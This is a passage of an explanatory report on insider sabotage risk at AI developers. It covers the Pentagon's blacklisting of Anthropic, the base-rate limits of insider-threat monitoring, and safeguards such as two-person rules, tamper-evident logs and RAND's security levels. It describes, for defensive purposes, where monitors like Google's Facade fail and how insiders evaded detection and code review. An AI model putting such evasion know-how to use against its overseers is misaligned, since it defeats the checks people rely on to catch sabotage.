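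The department was in effect treating its supplier as an insider. The comparison is reasonable as far as access goes, because a developer knows its model better than the customer does and supplies every copy. CISA already lists vendors among its examples of insiders. But unlike an insider acting alone, a company's managers would probably need the help or silence of several employees to plant a hidden behaviour, and any of those employees could leak the plan.

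A lone employee might also sabotage a model against the company's wishes, and an army cannot judge that risk from the contract. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms although hundreds of its staff had asked it to refuse classified work. Their protest shows that an army cannot infer the views of a supplier's staff from what its managers sign, though protesting openly is no reason to suspect them of sabotage. Excluding Anthropic protects the military from a rogue employee there, but the company that takes over the work could have one too.

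### Two laws and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Section 3252 of the military procurement code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, covers such acts by "any person" and uses "otherwise manipulate" in place of "otherwise subvert".

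In the case on Section 3252, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. In her view the law concerns covert acts, so it does not cover an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

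She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The last point is weaker evidence than the others, because a government could sensibly use a model to find software flaws and still keep it out of combat. But her ruling cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

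The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the challenge under Section 4713 and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

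The three judges disagreed at the hearing on 19 May. Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". Gregory Katsas set aside the dispute about a kill switch and said the government would still have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it.

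On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the plain sense of the word, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Under Section 4713 the company's motive does not matter. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

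Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed beside it. Otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

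Henderson's reading better fits the ordinary meaning of a security threat. The majority's concern about reliability is legitimate, since a restriction can stop an army from doing something whatever the supplier's motive. But the majority's definition puts a supplier that announces its restrictions in the same category as one that hides a backdoor. An army needs to distinguish the two because it can plan around a restriction it knows about.

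### No evidence of sabotage

The government produced no evidence in either case that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude or planned to. Lin wrote that the government had not identified "an articulable basis" for believing the company had tried to interfere with military operations or intended to. Michael had said the department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

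The appeal ruling does not contradict her on this. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also said it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

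Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In the meantime, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the military. The appeal ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

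### Depending on one supplier

An army can rely on a supplier like Anthropic for the uses that both sides accept. It can test a model and keep a copy that the supplier cannot technically withdraw. That protection weakens with time, because the supplier can refuse to sell newer models or attach new conditions to them. Katsas pointed out at the hearing that the department would soon need a newer model, and that AI in three months would be "totally different" from today's.

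This gives a supplier considerable power if it has no competitors. Claude was once the only AI model the US military used for its most sensitive intelligence and combat work. By March, Pentagon officials said they had also cleared models from OpenAI and xAI for classified systems, so the department could have bought the restricted services elsewhere and kept Claude for the rest.

The appeal court accepted the department's wish to make a "clean break" by removing Claude altogether, which would avoid a slow and costly review of each system. That is a fair reason to end a contract, especially when contractors have built the model into their own products. But the department could do that without calling the supplier a security threat, and Lin said it was free to choose another company through its normal procurement rules.

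## Can monitoring find a saboteur in time, and what do false accusations cost?

The US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic without evidence that the company had sabotaged anything. Employers making similar judgements about individual workers usually have more evidence, because they can check which files someone opened and ask colleagues how he behaves. But saboteurs are so rare that even an accurate monitoring programme will mostly flag innocent people.

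### What employers watch

Insider-threat programmes look for unusual downloads and for attempts to open files outside a person's job. Many also collect reports from colleagues and information about debts, drinking or family trouble. Allen, Parsons and colleagues write in *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective* that outsiders have seldom tested the models that turn such signs into predictions. They add that an employer can't judge a programme by the absence of incidents, because serious incidents are rare even where there is no programme.

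*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually detailed test of the software Google has used since 2018 to find suspicious access to documents, databases and internal websites. The software, also called Facade, represents each employee by the people he works with, such as those who attend his meetings or review his code, and each file by the people who have recently opened it. If the two groups have little in common, the access gets a high score. Analysts then investigate the employees with the most suspicious activity.

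For the test, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal work, including unpublished AI research and model weights. By investigating ten people a day, analysts would have found three or four of them. About one in 40 of the investigations, which would have numbered up to 140, would have caught an intruder. If analysts had instead picked 140 people at random from the staff of more than 100,000, they would have had at most about a one in 50 chance of finding any of the fifteen. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every intruder they investigate, so the real success rate would probably be lower.

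Facade cannot detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, as Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap in detecting sabotage, because an engineer who corrupts his own team's training code opens only files that he opens every day. The gap may also help some thieves. Linwei Ding copied Google's documents for nearly a year while Facade was in use, and if those documents were close to his own work, the software was unlikely to flag him.

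Colleagues can notice things that logs don't record, but they often keep quiet. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes a survey at a large energy organisation. Staff were less likely to intervene if the person they were worried about was senior, if they doubted that a report would stay confidential, or if the reporting process was unclear.

Life events are weaker evidence. Schouten cites a study of American spies in which a good or bad life event in the previous six to eight months helped trigger a third of the cases. But many loyal employees also marry, divorce or lose a parent in any eight-month period.

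Even close vetting misses dangerous people. The US military certifies the reliability of those who handle nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 1,000 certified service members at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, one killed himself, one committed a murder-suicide and two committed murder, all within a year. None of these acts was sabotage, but the vetting was meant to detect instability. But Schouten thinks a federal insider-threat programme probably stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant, from carrying out a mass attack.

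Leading AI developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI's security team found the recording device behind a television, but prosecutors say the suspect already had dozens of recordings.

### Five real risks among 5,000 staff

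Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are real risks. Its screening catches 90 per cent of the real risks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

real risks flagged = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

innocent people flagged = 0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 250

share of those flagged who are real risks = 4.5 / 254.5 ≈ 1.8 per cent

A flagged employee is therefore almost certainly innocent, even though the screening classifies 95 per cent of the staff correctly. If the company repeats the screening every month and the errors are random, it will flag 46 per cent of its innocent employees at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). In practice, it would probably flag the same innocent people repeatedly.

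The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare real cases are. Stefan Axelsson warned computer security researchers about it in 2000, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. Kantchelian and colleagues at Google consider even a 1 per cent rate unusable.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The table shows what happens if the company gives everyone it has flagged a second check of the same accuracy, and then a third.

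| Checks failed | Real risks still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are real risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8 per cent |
| Two | 4.1 | 12.5 | 24 per cent |
| Three | 3.6 | 0.6 | 85 per cent |

Each check a person fails multiplies the odds that they are a real risk by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). But some real risks pass each check, so after three checks the company has missed 1.4 of the five on average.

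Independent checks are hard to find. An employee with a dying parent may log in at strange hours and seem distant to his manager, and so fail two checks for the same innocent reason. If half of the 250 innocent people also fail the second check, the share of real risks rises only to about 3 per cent. A manager who knows that someone failed the first check is not independent either.

The same arithmetic applies to the polygraph, or lie detector, which several American agencies use to screen staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a test more accurate than a real polygraph is likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Examiners can reduce that number to 39, but then eight of the spies pass.

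Someone who fails a test is much more likely to be guilty if investigators already have other evidence against them. In one of the National Research Council's examples, a suspect who seemed 50 per cent likely to be guilty before the test is 81 per cent likely after failing it. If one person in a workforce of 1,000 is guilty, an employee who fails the same test is only 0.4 per cent likely to be guilty. The Council therefore advised agencies to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. It expected a combination of methods to work better, but found no serious studies of such screening.

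Waiting for more evidence lowers the risk of a false accusation but gives a saboteur more time. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for decoys, fake files or controls that nobody needs for normal work. An innocent employee may open one by accident, so an employer can wait for a second or third visit before accusing anyone.

For example, suppose that a company has 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, and that innocent staff open a decoy once a year on average and malicious staff once a week. If the company flags people the first time they open a decoy, over four weeks it flags about 370 innocent people and 4.9 of the five malicious ones. If it waits until they open a second, it flags only 14 innocent people and still catches 4.5 of the five, but catching them takes two weeks on average instead of one. The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of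 his company's data needed only 17 hours. Mehrani and colleagues find that waiting can reduce the total cost, but that an employer should act the first time if an undetected insider would do enough damage. Their results come from a mathematical model, not from a workplace.

Two detectors can have the same accuracy score but very different false-alarm rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models as detectors of insider threats in an invented company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on a standard measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, but DeepSeek's false-positive rate on ordinary activity was 2.1 per cent and Llama's was 81.3 per cent. DeepSeek flagged three people in all, while Llama flagged 41. An employer that chose a detector based on this score alone could end up investigating nearly everyone.

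### Warnings that organisations ignored

Known offenders have often worried the people around them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers beforehand. Bunn and Sagan blame incentives for much of the failure to act on such warnings.

In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. An FBI-managed task force in San Diego also had his emails to a suspected foreign terrorist.

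Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody stopped him. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. His superiors at the Walter Reed hospital knew he would soon move to Fort Hood, where others would be responsible for him. Some officers also feared disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. His superiors gave him good reviews despite his very poor work.

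An official on the FBI's Washington task force then read those reviews and decided that the emails were research. Nobody there interviewed Hasan or spoke to his colleagues, so the Washington review relied on the same reports that had hidden the problem and was not an independent check. The San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was monitoring his messages. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan says he was stunned by how creatively people reinterpret strong evidence to fit their belief that a colleague is loyal.

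Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned some of them to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of his fellow union members reported it, although the rules required them to. Police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan report no damage at the plants, so the case doesn't show that the coworkers' silence caused any harm there.

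An insider may also know how the monitoring works. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided job changes that would have required a polygraph. The National Research Council judged that he would probably have passed one anyway.

False alarms can cause people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. Guards who heard hammering on the wall before dawn assumed it was construction work.

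Bunn and Sagan chose cases that ended badly, so their work doesn't show how many employees made similar remarks and never hurt anyone. But Hasan's emails were much stronger evidence than a bad mood or a divorce, because very few loyal officers write to terrorists. The Army could have investigated the emails without treating every unhappy psychiatrist as a suspect.

### The sailor blamed for the *Iowa*

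On 19 April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa*. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Navy announced that the cause was "most probably" the deliberate act of one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, and said he was upset about a failing friendship with another sailor, Kendall Truitt.

The suspicion grew out of Hartwig's life insurance policy. In Task & Purpose's *Remembering the USS Iowa explosion and aftermath*, Truitt recalls mentioning to Hartwig's family that he was the beneficiary. They wrote to members of Congress that it was unfair for him to get the money, and Truitt became a suspect. Another sailor, David Smith, told investigators that Hartwig had discussed a bomb timer with him, but later claimed that the investigators had coerced him into saying so.

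One of the Navy's endorsements of the finding, quoted in US Deadly Events' *USS Iowa No. 2 Turret Explosion*, relied partly on evidence about Hartwig's "lifestyle and thought patterns". Investigators had collected much of this evidence because they already suspected him, so although it seemed to support the bomb theory, it was not an independent check. Anyone who searches a young man's letters and friendships for signs of instability has a good chance of finding some.

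Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories then reviewed the Navy's technical work and could neither confirm nor disprove that somebody had caused the explosion deliberately, according to GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991). Tests showed that ramming the bags of gunpowder too far into the gun could have set them off by accident. Time's *Without Clear Proof* reports that in October 1991 the head of the Navy, Admiral Frank Kelso, said that no certain answer could be found and expressed regret to Hartwig's family.

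Hartwig's family had lived with the accusation for about two years. His father told reporters what it was like to have a relative "blamed for something he didn't do", in Deseret News' *Navy's apology pleases father of gunner blamed in ship blast* (1991). The accusation could also have led to more deaths. If the explosion that killed Hartwig was an accident, crews on the Navy's other battleships, which had the same guns, faced the same danger while the Navy blamed him.

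Unlike Hartwig, the sailor accused of starting the 2020 fire on the assault ship *Bonhomme Richard* was alive to defend himself. Prosecutors argued that he was resentful after leaving training for the SEALs, the Navy's special forces. He was acquitted, which leaves the Navy without a proven culprit, though the fire may still have been deliberate. The Navy's own investigation found that poorly maintained firefighting equipment and a badly organised response had allowed the fire to destroy the ship, and convicting the sailor would not have corrected either fault.

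### Rocket designers under suspicion

In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police arrested many weapons designers as "wreckers", the official word for people who supposedly sabotaged industry. They arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in 1937 and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in 1938. Interrogators beat Korolev, and the state sent him to a labour camp in the Far East, where he nearly died. Both men later worked in prison design offices, where Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber.

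The authorities released Tupolev in 1941 and Korolev in 1944, and eventually cleared both. Korolev went on to lead the development of the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a version of which launched Sputnik in 1957. The police had shot two leaders of his old rocket institute. It is hard to say how much these arrests delayed Soviet missiles, because the government also needed its engineers for more urgent work during the war. But the Soviet Union lost several years of work from some of its best designers while Germany was developing the V-2.

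The United States gave up a rocket designer, Qian Xuesen, to China. Qian, a Chinese-born engineer, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of having been a communist, which he denied. It prevented him from leaving the country until 1955, when it sent him to China. He soon took charge of China's missile research.

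Nobody proved that Qian had spied or sabotaged anything. He had applied for American citizenship before losing his clearance, so he might well have stayed. China would probably have built missiles without him, since it had other engineers and early help from the Soviet Union, but he gave the programme an experienced leader.

### Does monitoring create resentment?

Monitoring also affects employees whom nobody has accused. The National Research Council reports that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and in effect suspended the officers concerned, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". A separate commission found that polygraph screening had caused severe morale problems at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The council warned that fear of a false result could also make people less productive or deter them from taking such jobs.

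These reports are about morale, so they can't show that monitoring turns loyal staff into saboteurs. They are also about the polygraph, which is more intrusive than a record of which files someone has opened. Skarlicki and Folger's factory survey gives some reason for concern, because workers who thought the company's procedures were unfair retaliated more. On that evidence, suspending someone for years without an explanation seems more likely to provoke retaliation than keeping the same logs on everyone. Disgruntled employees are also less likely to report odd behaviour, according to Bunn and Sagan, so harsh monitoring could deprive an employer of some of its best information.

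### Which error costs more?

A missed insider can do far more damage than a single false accusation. Hasan killed thirteen people, and the FBI called Hanssen's spying possibly the worst intelligence disaster in American history. But in the company of 5,000, a single check flags about 55 innocent people for every real risk. Dismissing everyone it flags would make sense only if stopping one real risk prevented more harm than the company would do by wrongly dismissing 55 people, some of whom might be as valuable as Korolev or Qian.

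Wrongly flagging someone does less harm if the company only looks more closely at the people it flags. One analyst could discreetly review the records of all 254 in about three months, at two hours each. Suspending all 254 would remove 5 per cent of the workforce and show everyone whom the company suspected. After three independent checks, about six real risks remain for every innocent person, so suspension is much easier to justify.

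The Army and the Navy made opposite errors, but neither properly tested its first explanation. Nobody on the Washington task force asked Hasan's colleagues about him, which would have taken a few hours. The Navy publicly blamed Hartwig before Sandia's engineers had checked whether the gun could have exploded by accident.

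## Which safeguards limit the harm one insider can do?

Monitoring meant to identify dangerous employees mostly flags innocent ones. An employer can also arrange the work so that nobody, trusted or not, can do much damage alone. These safeguards apply to all staff, so they don't single anyone out as a suspect, but they slow the work down. Some also protect a company's secrets in ways that make sabotage harder to notice.

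### Reading and changing

An employee needs read access to leak a file and write access to sabotage it, and a company can grant the two separately. An engineer who can read a model's training code but not change it could sell the method to a competitor but couldn't spoil the training run.

Least access means giving each worker only the permissions the job requires. Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to whole projects. The table compares these two with six other safeguards. Its entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how well theirs perform.

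| Safeguard | What it limits | What gets past it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Leaks and sabotage outside a person's own work | Anything the job allows | Small: waiting for permissions |
| Compartmentalisation | Leaks about other projects | Leaks and sabotage within the project | Large: teams repeat one another's mistakes |
| Two-person rule | Sabotage or copying of weights by one person | Two people working together; a careless partner | A wait before each sensitive action |
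| Review of code changes | Crude sabotage and some careless work | Subtle faults, poisoned data, leaks | Moderate: colleagues' time |
| Tamper-evident logs | Hidden sabotage and copying, after the event | Conversations and memory | Almost none |
| Saved copies of training runs | Lasting damage from deletion or bad code | Leaks; faults already in the copies | Small: storage and brief pauses |
| Independent re-testing | Faked results and obvious loss of quality | Hidden behaviours, leaks | Days or weeks before release |
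| Removing access at dismissal | Sabotage and copying by former staff | Memory; code planted earlier | Small: a worse handover |

Almost none of these safeguards prevent workers from withholding effort. Reviewers may reject careless code, but they can't make a researcher think harder about his next experiment. Extra approvals even give discontented staff a new way to work to rule. A reviewer who insists on checking every line can hold up a whole team while following the company's procedures.

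### A second person

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to jointly approve or carry out a sensitive action, such as copying a model's weights. A saboteur then needs an accomplice or a partner who isn't paying attention.

Suppose five of a company's 5,000 staff are malicious. If software assigns the second approver at random, a malicious employee has a less than one in a thousand chance (4 in 4,999) of being paired with another. If he can choose the approver, he will look for a friend who approves things without reading them. Random assignment requires nothing extra where many people are qualified to approve the action, but a small specialist team may have only one other person who understands it.

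Insiders sometimes work together. Schouten describes a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes outside the nuclear industry, which treated insiders who conspired with other insiders as a separate category. Money motivated 92 per cent of them, compared with 68 per cent of the insiders who acted alone. A two-person rule is therefore probably better at stopping an angry employee, who would have to find someone equally angry, than a thief who can offer a share of the proceeds. The rule is also vulnerable to coercion, as in the Northern Irish bank robbery.

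Code review applies the same rule to software. One engineer proposes a change, and another has to approve it before it takes effect. If 100 engineers each make two changes a day, and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 50 hours a day, or about 6 per cent of their combined working time. Engineers may lose more time waiting, because they often can't continue until someone has approved their last change.

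Review works best when one small change can't do much harm. Suppose reviewers catch half of all subtly harmful changes. A saboteur who needs only one change has an even chance of success. If he needs four, the chance that all of them get through is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent, and each failure could expose him.

Requiring a second person to review changes works only if nobody can bypass the review. According to xAI, the employee who altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed the company's review process. A company can prevent this by having its servers refuse to run any code that a second person hasn't approved.

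### Logs, copies and tests

Logs record who opened or changed what, but a saboteur with enough access can delete the entries about himself. In a tamper-evident log, the software gives each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The company also has to keep a recent code where the saboteur can't reach it, or he could recalculate the codes to hide his changes.

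An automatic record of every change to the training software, with an alert for unreviewed changes, doesn't prevent sabotage, but it shortens the search for the cause. Tian's former colleagues describe a three-month search at ByteDance, which such a record might have reduced to days.

Saved copies of a half-trained model limit what a saboteur can destroy, but how quickly the company notices the fault matters more than how often it saves. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, a training run on 16,000 chips costs $32,000 an hour. If the company saves a copy every hour and notices a fault at once, it loses at most an hour's work. If it takes two weeks to notice, it has to repeat nearly $11 million of computing, however often it saved.

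Having a second, independent team re-test a model before release protects against an insider who fakes a test result. The second team should test a trusted copy of the model and choose its own questions. Otherwise an insider could give both teams the same substitute model, or train the model to pass a test he has already seen.

Removing access at dismissal takes little effort and would have prevented a good deal of known sabotage. Most of the computer saboteurs whom Keeney and colleagues studied had already left their jobs when they attacked, and the engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of data used an old password that still worked. But closing an account can trigger planted code, as it did at Eaton, so a company needs to check what a departing engineer has installed.

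### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to turn such safeguards into a standard for AI. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), drawing on interviews with some 30 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and in government. Each level describes an attacker the company should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

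| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures concerning people with access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Permissions by role; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; regular training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme |
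| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; no personal devices nearby; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with access; a completely separate network |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL3 also includes sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, which might have uncovered the recorder in OpenAI's meeting room sooner.

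The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops 90 per cent of attacks, two layers let through one attack in 100 and four let through one in 10,000. This calculation applies better to outsiders than to insiders, because an engineer whose job takes him through three of the four layers has only one left to defeat.

SL4 also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Suppose a model sends its users 2 gigabytes of text a day, and the hardware allows twice that. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need 1,000 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work. The limits also do little to protect ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues,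 who devised a parallel set of levels for ideas, accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed most about the measures at SL4 and SL5 that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

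RAND's levels concern only the theft of weights. Some of the measures, such as SL3's frequent comparison of systems with a trusted version, also hinder saboteurs. But a company could reach a high level without reviewing its training data or repeating its safety tests, because neither affects whether someone can steal the weights.

### Certifying people who handle nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces also restrict access, and they try to make sure the people who have it are dependable. Since the Cold War, the United States has run personnel reliability programmes for those who handle nuclear weapons. Officials examine candidates' backgrounds and health before certifying them, and are supposed to withdraw certification from anyone who later becomes unreliable.

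In one year, three certified service members at the Bangor submarine base killed people, a rate about 30 times the American homicide rate at the time. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a researcher chose to write about that base and year after the killings. But the base then housed 1,700 nuclear weapons, so even a few failures of certification are serious.

Schouten argues that most malicious insiders probably develop their motive after they join, so even a perfect check at hiring would miss them. Later checks depend on access to medical records, on examiners who know how to interpret them and on colleagues who report what they see. A shortage of qualified staff can also tempt an organisation to lower its standards.

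Staff in a reliability programme may avoid treatment for depression or drinking because they fear losing their certificate, which can leave problems hidden. Schouten recommends encouraging staff to seek help. An employer could support this by temporarily moving someone to other duties without treating the move as a punishment.

American investigators believe that Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and nobody has established a motive. He lost access to the anthrax laboratory only years after the attacks, following several safety violations that were probably due to his declining health.

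A frontier lab could copy parts of this kind of programme, such as repeated checks on the few people who can alter a finished model. Certifying them should not be a reason to relax the two-person rule.

### What the AI companies promise

Anthropic has described its safeguards against insiders in more detail than most. In October 2024, before any model had to meet its stricter "ASL-3" security standard, the company published non-binding plans for meeting that standard. According to Anthropic (2026), the plans included several levels of clearance, compulsory review of production code and approval by several people for access to model weights. Staff would have to justify each request for access and would receive it only temporarily. The company also planned to set out fake model weights as decoys.

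In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working under the influence of a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Ordinary disgruntled employees presumably remained covered. But the insider who could do the most damage is a senior engineer who understands the security system, and the new version may well exclude him as sophisticated.

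The exclusion probably still applies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but did not commit to extending them to the excluded insiders. Its summaries of the next three revisions don't mention insiders. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same main chapters as the February version.

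Version 3.0 does make a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, though Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Once AI can greatly accelerate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

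At that stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work in one place and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff. That could catch an engineer altering training data, but it would also produce false alarms, and whoever controls the logs and the searching AI would become a powerful insider too. Anthropic's commitment to such plans has also weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy obliged the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now calls the goals in its security plans public targets rather than hard commitments.

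The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security roughly in line with RAND's levels. For most dangerous capabilities they recommend SL2, which does not cover insiders. They recommend defences against insiders mainly for models that could greatly speed up AI research (SL3) or automate it (SL4).

OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. It made its most specific recent statements about access in reply to criticism from its own staff.

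### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had complained about lax security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The article, carried by NDTV, cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had taken their concerns to top executives and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

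Their main complaint was about least access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single collection, or "monorepo", so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The collection's size and complexity may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Three people also said that staff often modified internal tools, including the sealed-off environments for testing new models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

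OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, that the monorepo contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This reply is largely compatible with the complaints. A company can restrict access to its weights and still let thousands of people read code that would help a competitor, and it can review its tools regularly now without having done so before.

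The sources are anonymous, and people who have lost an argument with management may remember it unfairly. But other events support their accounts. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told staff that April but did not tell the police, because they didn't think a foreign government was involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who warned the board about security, said the company later dismissed him for it. OpenAI denied this.

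In July 2026, outside researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts, reached the monorepo, and reported the problem to OpenAI. Wide employee access made this break-in more serious, because an outsider with an employee's password has the same permissions as the employee. Prosecutors also allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding the recorder, used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Limiting what each person can open achieves little if they can use a search tool that reads everything, unless the tool has the same limits as the person using it.

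According to a separate New York Times report, summarised in Ekonomist's *Çalışanlar uyardı ama OpenAI hız dedi*, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company wasn't watching its models closely enough during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible. The warning was about monitoring AI systems rather than staff, but the reply suggests the same preference for speed.

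OpenAI has started to give up some of that speed for security. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. In early November it announced another "internal security sprint" with Cathedral Systems, a company that had recently claimed to have hacked Anthropic. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would also pay outsiders up to $172,000 for finding an exceptional flaw. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses that let outsiders in, but they are less useful against an engineer who misuses the access his job gives him, unless the testers also act as a dishonest employee would.

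### A single state project

Some people think only a government could provide the security that the most capable models will need. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at every mental task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist.

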